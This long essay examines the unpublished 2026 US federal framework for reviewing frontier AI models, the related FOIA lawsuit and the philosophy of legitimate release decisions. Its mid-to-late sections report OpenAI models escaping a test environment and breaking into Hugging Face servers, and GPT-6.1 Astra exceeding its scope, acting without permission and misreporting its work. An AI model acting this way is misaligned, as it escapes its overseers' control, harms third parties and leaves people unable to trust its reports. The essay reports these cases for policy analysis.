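In the summer of 2026, the US federal government began reviewing frontier models under a framework it has not published. Outsiders who want to judge these reviews therefore cannot see the rules or the results. California and the European Union have published their disclosure rules, although many of the documents those rules cover stay private.

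The evidence about the reviews varies in quality. The executive order behind them is public, and so are the court filings in a lawsuit over the framework, although a plaintiff's complaint contains allegations rather than findings. The government has also had to describe some of the documents it refuses to release. Much of the other evidence comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

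### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the federal government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A legal summary on Mondaq mentions an earlier plan for a 90-day review, but the final version allowed at most 30 days.

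Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the lawsuit, describes the order's main provisions. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process and, with developers, a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process would determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't define. A developer could use the framework to find out whether its model was covered before giving the government early access. The framework would also provide for selecting trusted partners.

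The threshold is secret too. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". People outside the federal process cannot tell whether a model was not reviewed because it was clearly weaker or because it missed the threshold by one task, as in the invented hacking test. However, the order does not classify the framework itself, and the later dispute centered on this point.

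A separate part of the order called for a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies could coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. The White House announced it on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE, but did not identify the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority. A senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September.

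Participation is formally voluntary, since the order rules out mandatory licensing. But the Mondaq summary, written by lawyers, says it may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that stays out risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

### Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

The government could also restrict a model by means other than the order. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a directive to Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy, the directive caused the public to lose access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide within 90 minutes. Export controls normally restrict the supply of goods and technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Protect Democracy alleges that the government had never used the authority behind the directive to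 control access to an AI model.

Mythos 5 came back first, but only for organisations that government agencies had designated trusted partners. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them remain secret. On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, the bureau lifted all its controls on both models.

How officials reached these decisions is still unclear. Protect Democracy gives the date, the type of legal authority and the effect of the directive, but it cites no test result that led to the controls and no finding that justified lifting them. Its account also does not mention CAISI, though this is weak evidence about the institute's influence, because an outside organisation would not know which reports officials had received. The known events are equally consistent with a careful decision based on an alarming test and an improvised decision that CAISI's testers had no part in. Officials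 may have lifted the controls because Anthropic fixed a problem or accepted conditions, or because the first alarm was mistaken.

The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. Protect Democracy alleges that in late June OpenAI negotiated a private agreement with the government to limit distribution of its most advanced models to government-vetted partners. It makes the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes a claim but has no first-hand knowledge of it. The group does not name the models, but the timing points to GPT-5.6. If an agreement did delay GPT-5.6's general release, the public does not know who proposed the delay or whether a test result contributed to it.

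Neither episode followed the procedure in the order, because the framework did not exist yet. The order does not require developers to take part in the review, but the June directive gave them a strong reason to do so. A developer deciding in August whether to volunteer a model would have known that Anthropic had lost its worldwide market for two models in an hour and a half.

CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed in these months. Its joint reports with AISI in late 2024 had let outsiders compare a developer's claims with a government's findings. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why publication had suddenly stopped, according to the news agency AP. AP does not say who made the decision or why.

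### A finished framework with few readers

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework had been ready by the deadline. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Axios reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies.

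Observers had expected to see the details because the order did not classify the framework. Axios reported that the document was supposed to cover topics including confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of intellectual property while the government holds a model. These are mostly rules for handling a model, and publishing them would not necessarily reveal how the government tests one. The official said that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

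Six weeks after the deadline, the framework was still unpublished. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even acknowledge that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive". The public knows about that review because OpenAI chose to mention it. If another developer had declined to submit an equally capable model, nobody would have had to announce the refusal.

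Smaller companies have a more practical complaint, because three of the largest developers helped shape the rules and most of their competitors have not seen them. Protect Democracy argues that new entrants depend on access to frontier systems, and that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. Business customers cannot find out whether their suppliers have early access, and companies the government leaves out cannot find out why.

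Protect Democracy is an advocacy group that does not build models, so the losses it describes are not its own. But the disadvantage follows from any system of early access whose members and criteria are secret. Suppose a start-up sells software that finds security flaws, and a rival gets a new frontier model a month earlier as a trusted partner. The rival's product improves, and the start-up loses customers without knowing why. It cannot apply for the same access or contest its exclusion if it does not know there was a selection. The government may have good security reasons for choosing the rival, but publishing the criteria would at least let the start-up try to meet them.

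### Attempts to see the rules

The objections came from both left and right. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually campaigns for less regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The letter warns that secrecy would probably reduce public trust, and argues that more public discussion would help the government keep its lead over China, one of the administration's own main aims. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, another signatory, told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law on these matters.

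On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names, the legal authority and the criteria for access. It filed the requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles people to government records unless an exemption applies. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked agencies to justify any refusals in a "Vaughn index", a list of withheld records.

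On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued two White House offices (the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy) and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Its motion asked the court to order a complete search by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September (Protect Democracy, 2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) lists supporting declarations from several people, including Josh Becker, a California state senator, and Justin Hendrix, the editor of the website Tech Policy Press.

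One argument for speed was that Congress would soon have to decide whether to renew the liability protections behind GOLD EAGLE. Another was that developers release frontier models every few weeks or months, so several could pass through the review before an ordinary FOIA case ended. Protect Democracy argued that the information might be useless by then.

Protect Democracy's remaining argument concerns an accident in July, when OpenAI models in internal testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another independent evaluation organisation, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts the same day. Protect Democracy contrasts this openness with the government's secrecy, and points out that evaluators trying to prevent a repeat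 cannot find out whether the federal review tests for this kind of failure. The comparison is slightly unfair to the government, since describing a past accident may carry less risk than describing current tests. It is fairer when applied to the procedural rules, which were all that Protect Democracy had requested.

The first 132 pages of records arrived within two weeks of the lawsuit. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and showed page after page of grey redactions in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). He could learn almost nothing from the records except that Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

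### The index of 30 October

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for all four defendants. It had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

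Protect Democracy posted the letter and the index online. The most detailed account of them is *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from Bot Mutiny, a small website that tracks AI disputes.

| Withheld records | Date (2026) | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
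| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified national security information. In its letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This is hard to reconcile with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or the government may have classified the document later. Alternatively, only some passages may be classified, for example because they refer to the secret threshold. Agencies normally black out such passages and release the rest, but the government rules out even a partial release.

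Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also shields companies in GOLD EAGLE. The Act clearly fits threat information that a company has passed to the government, but it is less clear why it should cover rules that the government wrote itself.

Exemption 4 protects confidential commercial information. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the cyber director's office. A developer has an ordinary business interest in keeping its customers' names from competitors, and an attacker might want to know which organisations hold an unreleased model. Neither concern would prevent the government from publishing its selection criteria. The explanation also lends some support to the smaller companies' complaint, because if trusted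 partners come from developers' customer lists, an organisation that is not already a customer may have no way to be selected.

Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president. Courts have mostly applied the protection for deliberations to advice that officials give before a decision, so it fits the draft order of May better than a finished framework. The government may have a stronger claim if the framework was part of a communication with the president. Bot Mutiny does not report which of these privileges the government invoked for the framework.

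In the index of the secret documents, the earliest message about trusted partners is from 25 June, more than five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore clearing organisations for early access to a covered model before they had finished the rules. This fits the allegations about Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although the index does not show which companies received the messages.

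The framework is also only seven pages long, a small fraction of the length of OpenAI's system card for Astra. Seven pages could set out a sensible procedure, but would leave little room for detailed safeguards on all the subjects that Axios listed. There may be annexes or separate agreements with each company, but the index includes none, nor any record of GOLD EAGLE's terms.

The only record that the government identified as explaining its legal authority for both programmes is the draft executive order, which it considers privileged. Bot Mutiny reports that the draft includes discussion between the cyber director's office and the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch.

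A judge can reject these claims and read the documents privately before deciding. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on them by 6 November. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, much would remain undisclosed, because the narrowed request does not cover the evidence behind the June export controls or the results of any test.

### The administration's reasons

The White House has argued that parts of the evaluation need to remain secret and that tests related to national security may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a reasonable defence of keeping a test of cyber abilities secret, but a weaker reason for not telling the public how a company becomes a trusted partner or which law allows the government to run the programme. The October letter adds the more specific grounds of customer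 confidentiality and the privacy of legal and presidential advice.

The administration also wants to avoid slowing down American developers, a concern that had already led Trump to call off the first signing. A private, voluntary process may be quicker than a public one, and companies may share more about a model's weaknesses if they do not expect the press to report them. But the coalition's conservative signatories presumably want speed too, and they still asked for the rules. Publishing a seven-page framework need not delay any review, and it might save time for developers trying to work out whether their models are covered.

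Critics are less willing to accept national security as a reason because of how the government has used it against Anthropic. The company had objected to the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with it, and the Defense Department designated it a "supply-chain risk". On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, permanently blocked the designation as unlawful retaliation, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", and found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

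That case concerned a different department and a different power from the June export controls, so it does not show that the controls were also retaliation. Lin could reach her conclusion because she had the administrative record, including evidence of what officials had said and done at the time. The public has no comparable record for the June decisions. If the government had sound reasons, the secrecy also prevents it from getting credit for them.

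### What is still unknown

Conner raised several of the following questions in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Others come from the court papers and press reports.

- Which models does the framework cover? Protect Democracy describes it as applying to certain models whose developers do not release their code, which might leave out open models of similar ability.
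- Who has a copy, and which developers apart from OpenAI have submitted a model?
- What happens if a review finds a serious danger and the developer wants to go ahead anyway? The order creates no licence for the government to refuse, but officials have already used export controls to stop access.
- How does an organisation become a trusted partner, and can it challenge a rejection?
- Did CAISI test Mythos 5, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 before the decisions in June, and did the officials who made those decisions see its results?
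- Does the framework stop developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments?

Congress may get answers before the courts do. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. Committees can issue subpoenas, and the FOIA exemptions do not allow agencies to withhold records from Congress. The White House could still claim executive privilege, and a committee that received the framework might have to keep it confidential.

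### CAISSI's leadership and reporting line

By November the testing institute, now called CAISSI, was poorly placed to fill the gap. AP reported on 8 November that it had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, its parent institute, was also serving as its acting director. CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support.

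The same report contains a more serious claim with weaker sourcing. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, told AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The headline of PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carried the same story, attributes the claim to unnamed sources, while the headline in the newspaper La Nación presents it as established fact.

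An earlier report, also based on unnamed officials, is consistent with this account. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce Department official said the two men became involved in about April, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited them to manage the institute jointly. A White House official spoke of coordination problems.

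Kratsios and Cairncross head the two White House offices that Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework. If the reports are right, the heads of the offices keeping the review rules secret also supervise the government's testers. Critics told AP that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because a larger budget would let CAISSI run better tests but would not give it more freedom to publish the results.

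The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISSI. Its statement referred to Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and to a report on AI risks he had commissioned from his science advisers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing still has when the administration also encourages companies to hire their own evaluators. The six companies in a voluntary White House accord have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

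AP compares CAISSI with the federal agency that crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. A car maker that disputes a crash result has to argue against published measurements. CAISSI shares its recent findings only with the government and the companies it chooses. If an official softened a finding, the public would have no original to compare it with.

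## What makes a release decision legitimate

Secrecy about testing is a political problem only if outsiders are entitled to know more than they do. Release decisions have something in common with a bakery's recipes, which customers have no right to see, and with a court's verdict, where the defendant has a right to the evidence. People who disagree about the secrecy often disagree about which comparison fits.

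### Legality, popularity and trust

A decision-maker or procedure is legitimate if the people affected have good reason to accept its decisions, even ones they dislike. A footballer who thinks the referee got a penalty wrong can still accept it, because the league appointed the referee and both teams knew the rules. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call such reasons "content-independent", since they hold whether or not the particular decision is good.

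Legitimacy also has two meanings, which Buchanan and Keohane distinguish. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. Popularity establishes only sociological legitimacy. If nine in ten people approved of a developer's decisions because they had never heard about its failed tests, their approval would not show that the decisions deserved it.

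Obeying the law is not enough to make a release decision legitimate either. Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that an international body is legitimate as long as states created it by the proper legal procedure, because many states are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens. Legality shows even less about whether the release of an AI model is legitimate, since a developer in Britain or the United States needs nobody's permission to release one. But an institution can be legitimate without being perfectly just. People who disagree about what is just still need institutions they can all support, so accepting only perfectly just ones would be self-defeating. Someone might think a developer's threshold is too high and still accept it if the company had set it by a fair procedure.

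Trust is different from legitimacy. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) recalls Confucius's advice that a ruler who cannot keep all of weapons, food and trust should give up trust last. However, people can trust a ruler who does not deserve it. In the Holberg Prize interview *What ought we do?*, O'Neill argues that trustworthiness matters more than trust, and that it is difficult to match the two. A survey can measure how many people trust a developer, but not whether they are right to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust also suggests that people may be unable to make themselves trust someone without any evidence that the person is trustworthy.

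Even a trustworthy decision-maker can lack legitimacy. If a skilled and honest mechanic takes your car from the street and repairs the brakes without asking, you may be glad of the result, but the mechanic had no right to take it.

### Participation, procedure and results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described two sources of democratic legitimacy, input and output, and his 1999 work on the European Union made the terms standard in the field. Input is participation by the people, mainly through elections. Output is how well the resulting policies solve the people's problems. Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds throughput, the quality of the process between the two, which she judges by competence, accountability, transparency and openness to the people affected. She too uses the term "black box", for what happens inside government between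 citizens' demands and finished policies. Schmidt (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, also uses plainer names: political legitimacy for input, procedural legitimacy for throughput and performance legitimacy for output.

| Source | General question | Question about a release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Could the people affected influence the decision, directly or through representatives? | Who set the acceptable level of risk, and whom did they consult? |
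| Throughput | Was the process competent, open and accountable? | Did the testers have enough time and access, and could anybody check their work? |
| Output | Did the decision solve the problem? | Did the model bring benefits without serious harm? |

Writers on the European Union often argue that good results can make up for weak participation, or the reverse. Schmidt thinks that a good process, by contrast, will not persuade the public to overlook bad results, but that an incompetent, corrupt or biased one makes people doubt everything else. If a model helped criminals shut down hospitals, good testing would do little to comfort the victims. But if the staff in the invented hacking test had swapped two tasks to get under the threshold, people who found out would have reason to doubt the company's next release, even if this one did no harm.

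### The argument for a deficit

The argument against current practice has three premises and concludes that release decisions have a legitimacy deficit, meaning that the people they affect get less justification than they are owed.

1. Release decisions impose risks and distribute power among people who take no part in them.
2. Whoever makes such decisions owes those people reasons that they or their representatives can examine.
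3. Present testing does not supply these reasons.
4. Release decisions therefore lack legitimacy.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, by the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022), gives the fullest defence of the duty to give reasons. Lazar defines power as the ability to shape the prospects, options and attitudes of people who cannot do the same in return. He argues that because such power threatens people's freedom and their standing as equals, a good purpose is not enough to justify it. The powerful must also use it properly and have the right to use it.

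Lazar derives a publicity requirement from this. When someone governs others and the stakes are high, reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out whether that person is doing so legitimately. He thinks a state could hardly count as legitimate if its citizens could never check how it uses its power or by what right, even if it always acted for good reasons. He also imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of the choice. When one of them orders you to pick something up, you can't tell the order from a stranger's bluff, so the town has failed to give these residents any authority.

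Lazar wants to know which rules the decision-makers applied, what evidence they used, who authorised them and whether a small change would have reversed the outcome. He does not ask for an account of every calculation inside a model. All of these questions make sense for a release decision, and answering the last one would have shown how fragile the verdict was in the invented hacking test. But Lazar was writing mainly about algorithms that governments and online platforms use to govern people, so applying his argument to the release of a model extends it.

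### Release as a private product decision

On one view, an AI developer owes the public what any manufacturer does, which is to obey the law and advertise honestly. Companies release new products every day without asking the public. A buyer who dislikes a phone's safety record can choose another brand, courts can award damages if the phone catches fire, and legislators can ban it. The view also has practical merit, because most releases are minor updates or models well below the frontier, and a company that had to justify each one in public would release fewer useful products.

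But buyers' choices protect only buyers. A hospital that declines to subscribe to a model still faces the risk that criminals will use the model against it. Lazar makes a similar point about online platforms, where one user's consent can harm people who never agreed to anything, and consent means little when users have no reasonable alternative. A release also shifts power, for example towards companies that get early access.

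Risk to third parties is not enough to make a release decision a public matter, however. Cars kill pedestrians, but nobody expects a public vote on each new model. Governments set safety standards, and carmakers have to meet them. The comparison is not enough to justify leaving AI release decisions to developers, because they set most of the thresholds themselves.

A more philosophical objection is that a developer does not rule anybody. Enoch writes in *On Estlund's democratic authority* that David Estlund calls a state legitimate when the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them. OpenAI commanded nobody when it released GPT-6 Astra, so on that definition the question of legitimacy hardly arises, or arises only for the governments that allowed the release.

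Not all philosophers put commands and obedience at the centre, though. Buchanan (2002), in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, separates legitimacy from authority and argues that legitimacy matters more for judging political power. Lazar goes further and applies standards of legitimacy to private power when the stakes are high. He thinks companies can govern when they fill a gap left by the state. A developer comes close to this when it decides how much help to attackers is tolerable and no public rule exists.

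The objection limits the argument. Lazar accepts that the standards can be very permissive when the stakes are low. A public duty to give reasons is plausible for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cyber abilities, but not for a small update to a shopping assistant.

### Good results and expert judgement

Someone might accept that a release affects outsiders but deny that they need reasons for it if the developer's decisions keep turning out well. Lazar considers a patient choosing between a treatment that doctors can explain and one that they can't explain but that works better. Most people would choose the more effective one.

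He replies that the same reasoning would also excuse a wise and kindly dictator. He adds that the patient's choice is reasonable because of features particular to medicine: trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients have grounds for trusting doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. These features are weaker in decisions about frontier models. The harms that worry people most are rare, so a short record without disasters is weak evidence of safety. If each of 20 releases carried a 2% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 without one would be 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, and the developer would look careful. The developer's interests also differ from the public's. Its staff would suffer in a catastrophe like everyone else, but the company gets the profit from an early release while much of the risk falls on others.

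The case for leaving release decisions to experts holds even if they sometimes make mistakes. Airline passengers cannot judge a stress test on a wing, and flying would become more dangerous if they voted on the results. The same is true of model tests. A voter who saw only GPT-6 Astra's raw score on the biological weapons questions might have thought the model safe, whereas OpenAI's specialists knew to account for its refusals. Public involvement also takes time and lets organised groups push for the answer that suits them.

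Joseph Raz's well-known theory of authority supports this kind of deference. Roughly, someone has authority over you if you would better meet the standards that already apply to you by following their instructions than by relying on your own judgement. On that theory, competent testers might have a strong claim to decide. Peter's *Political authority and expertise* quotes a critic of Raz who replies that authority also requires the standing to hold others to account, which knowledge alone does not obviously provide.

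Estlund develops a related reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. A dietician may know what you should eat, but has no right to lock your fridge. Estlund thinks power over others needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are.

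His reply is particularly relevant to thresholds. Specialists should normally prevail on technical questions, such as how often a model can break into a network. But how much of that ability society should tolerate, and for what benefits, is partly a question of values, on which a virologist or programmer has no special authority. Specialists are still needed to work out what each possible threshold would mean in practice.

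People can still decide to leave a judgement to specialists. In aviation, they have done so through elected legislatures, which created regulators with the power to ground aircraft. Investigators publish reports on crashes, and anyone can look up an airline's record. The arrangement can fail. American regulators had delegated part of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. But the failure was visible, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft.

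*Public conception of political authority* describes a legitimate authority as one that acts "in our name" and not merely "for us". A developer that tests a model with great care may be acting for the public, but to act in the public's name it would need some form of authorisation that the public could withdraw.

### Whether reports and governments already answer

Defenders of present practice can point to a good deal of published evidence, including unwelcome findings by outsiders in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. California's elected legislature has written disclosure duties into law. American voters chose a president who ruled out mandatory licensing, and leaving release decisions to companies is itself a democratic choice.

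Buchanan and Keohane write that accountability requires standards, information about whether the decision-maker meets them, and the ability to impose a penalty if not. Frontier developers mostly write their own standards. They publish plenty of information about tests, but much less about why the results justified a release. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's law equals about 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's most extensive duties.

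Buchanan and Keohane also want more than published information. Someone has to interpret it and get it to people who can act on it and have a motive to do so. Similarly, in the accounts Schmidt reviews, transparency becomes accountability only when a particular forum examines the decision-makers, as the European Parliament does with European commissioners. System cards have many attentive readers, but no equivalent body questions the company about them.

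Representatives can sometimes do this without the public seeing everything. Lazar accepts that secrecy may be necessary, for example when armed forces use AI against an enemy. Those forces should explain their decisions in a secure setting to elected representatives responsible for oversight. The European Union comes closer to this than California, because its AI Office sees developers' reasons for a release. The office's staff are not elected, but they work for the European Commission, which answers to the Parliament.

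The American federal review is harder to defend on these grounds because the administration has not published its framework. Lazar compares authorising someone to govern with giving consent, which is doubtful if you don't know what you are agreeing to. Voters may have authorised a light approach to AI, but they can hardly have authorised rules they were not allowed to read. People in other countries had no vote, although a model released in California can affect them just as much.

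Buchanan and Keohane wrote about a similar gap in bodies such as the World Trade Organization, whose decisions affect the whole world although there is no world electorate. They think it unrealistic to demand full democracy of such a body. Instead, they propose that it should have the continuing consent of democratic states, not persist in serious injustice, provide benefits that no feasible alternative could match, and act in line with its stated procedures and goals. It should also give outsiders the information and opportunity to challenge it, including over whom it answers to.

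Developers meet this standard unevenly. Their products bring large benefits, but democratic states neither created these companies nor agreed to their thresholds. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises only if the promises are specific. OpenAI's promise to limit further losses in monitoring is too vague for such a comparison.

Buchanan and Keohane also argue that the public can reasonably presume an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds information. They compare such an institution to someone who sells a used car and won't let a mechanic look at it, so that the buyer can reasonably assume the car is bad. They allow exceptions because openness can do harm, for instance by encouraging negotiators to posture. An institution can therefore rebut the presumption, but the burden of doing so falls on it.

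The premise that present testing fails to supply reasons is therefore too sweeping, and so is the conclusion that release decisions simply lack legitimacy. Lazar, like Buchanan and Keohane, treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. If European officials have read the full reasoning behind a release, that release has a better claim to acceptance, at least in Europe, than one that went through an unpublished American review. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that people should try to reform an institution that is legitimate but flawed, and should reject one only if it falls below the minimum for legitimacy. The evidence on model testing mostly supports reform.

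### A correct decision reached in secret

In a hypothetical case, a developer discovers that its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The developer says nothing publicly, spends three months adding effective safeguards, and then releases the model. Nobody is hurt, and nobody outside the company ever hears about the problem. It is hard to name anyone the decision harmed, and an announcement might have alerted people who wanted to misuse the model.

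Lazar would say that individuals may have no complaint here, but the political community does. He compares a society that cannot see the reasons for decisions made on its behalf to a person who lives by the horoscope and happens to prosper. That person has less control over their life than somebody who makes the same choices and understands why.

A second invented developer runs no serious tests, delays its model for three months because of a marketing dispute, and releases a model that, by luck, is harmless. Outsiders see a late release and no disaster in both cases, so they have no more reason to accept the careful developer's next decision than the careless one's.

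Some philosophers would object that a decision can be legitimate even if ordinary observers cannot tell. On their view, the careful developer acted legitimately and the public merely doesn't know it. That may be right, but it does little to help people decide whether to accept a company's decisions. A better defense of the careful developer is that its secrecy can be temporary. Lazar asks only that decision-makers be able to explain themselves if called on. If the company kept proper records and let a legislative committee or a regulator examine them later, its three months of silence would be much easier to justify.

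### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 is an example of unexplained caution. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release the model in October, but shelved it because it had failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and could handle complex work with less human help.

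Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" and fell short in how it told users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model carried on with a project without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain described a trade-off. The model was better than its predecessor at persisting with hard tasks, but NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the gains were not enough to make up for the problems.

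This is more explanation than many companies give for a delay, and the decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference. But outsiders could not check the explanation. Jain said that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out that the published account did not identify them. The press reports also did not give the scores, the passing threshold or the name of whoever made the final decision. The model's future was unclear too. Headlines variously described the release as shelved, paused, cancelled and scrapped.

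The facts are consistent with a careful company acting on a bad result, but also with one that had commercial doubts about the model, or that wanted to look responsible after a summer in which its agents had broken into other people's systems. Nothing in the reports suggests that Jain's account was false, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond OpenAI's own statements.

Withholding a model imposes less risk on the public than releasing it, so it plausibly requires less justification. OpenAI's standard for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra still matters, because it may also determine whether the model's successor is released. OpenAI had defended the release of GPT-6 Astra partly by saying that it respected restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after that model compared unfavourably with GPT-6 Astra. Both decisions fit a rule that each model must behave at least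 as well as the last, but they also fit a fixed standard that GPT-6 Astra met and GPT-6.1 Astra missed. Under the first rule, OpenAI would never have to say how much misbehaviour is acceptable, even though the same rate of misbehaviour can do more damage as models become more capable.

A company that shelves a model can still use it internally. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, but that does not establish the standard for models that only its own staff use. METR has warned that a model can do harm inside a company before any release.

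Current disclosure practices make cautious decisions especially hard to study. System cards and California's mandatory reports accompany releases, so there may be less public information about a model that fails its tests than about one that passes. OpenAI could have named the two evaluations and given both models' scores without revealing any test questions.

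## Which parts of testing need to stay secret

Some secrecy about AI tests is easy to defend. If a model writes a working cyber-attack during a test, the developer can explain its release decision without publishing the attack. Most of the disagreement is about safer material that developers and governments also keep secret, such as the definition of a covered model. Each of the four main reasons for secrecy applies much better to some parts of testing than to others.

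### Attackers, contamination, trade secrets and early warning

Test results can help attackers. If a report shows that a model can break into a certain kind of system, criminals learn which model to use and roughly what to ask it to do. Even a report of a failed attempt may save them time. Test records may also include the wording that got past the model's safeguards. Nobody can recall every copy after publication, and an attacker needs only one. Defenders may need months to repair every vulnerable system, and a developer cannot fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

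Published tests can also end up in a model's training data, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. In a test of dangerous abilities, a model that has memorised the answers looks more dangerous than it is. But a developer that wanted a low score could train its model to fail those particular questions, while leaving the ability available to anyone who asked differently. Good questions about virology or network security take specialists a long time to write, so a testing institute cannot easily replace them after every leak.

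Detailed test results can reveal trade secrets, such as how a company trained its model, which tools improve the model's performance and where it is still weak. A duty to publish everything might penalise careful developers, because a company that tests more would have to disclose more. Such a company might respond by testing less or by restricting outside evaluators, which would leave the public worse off.

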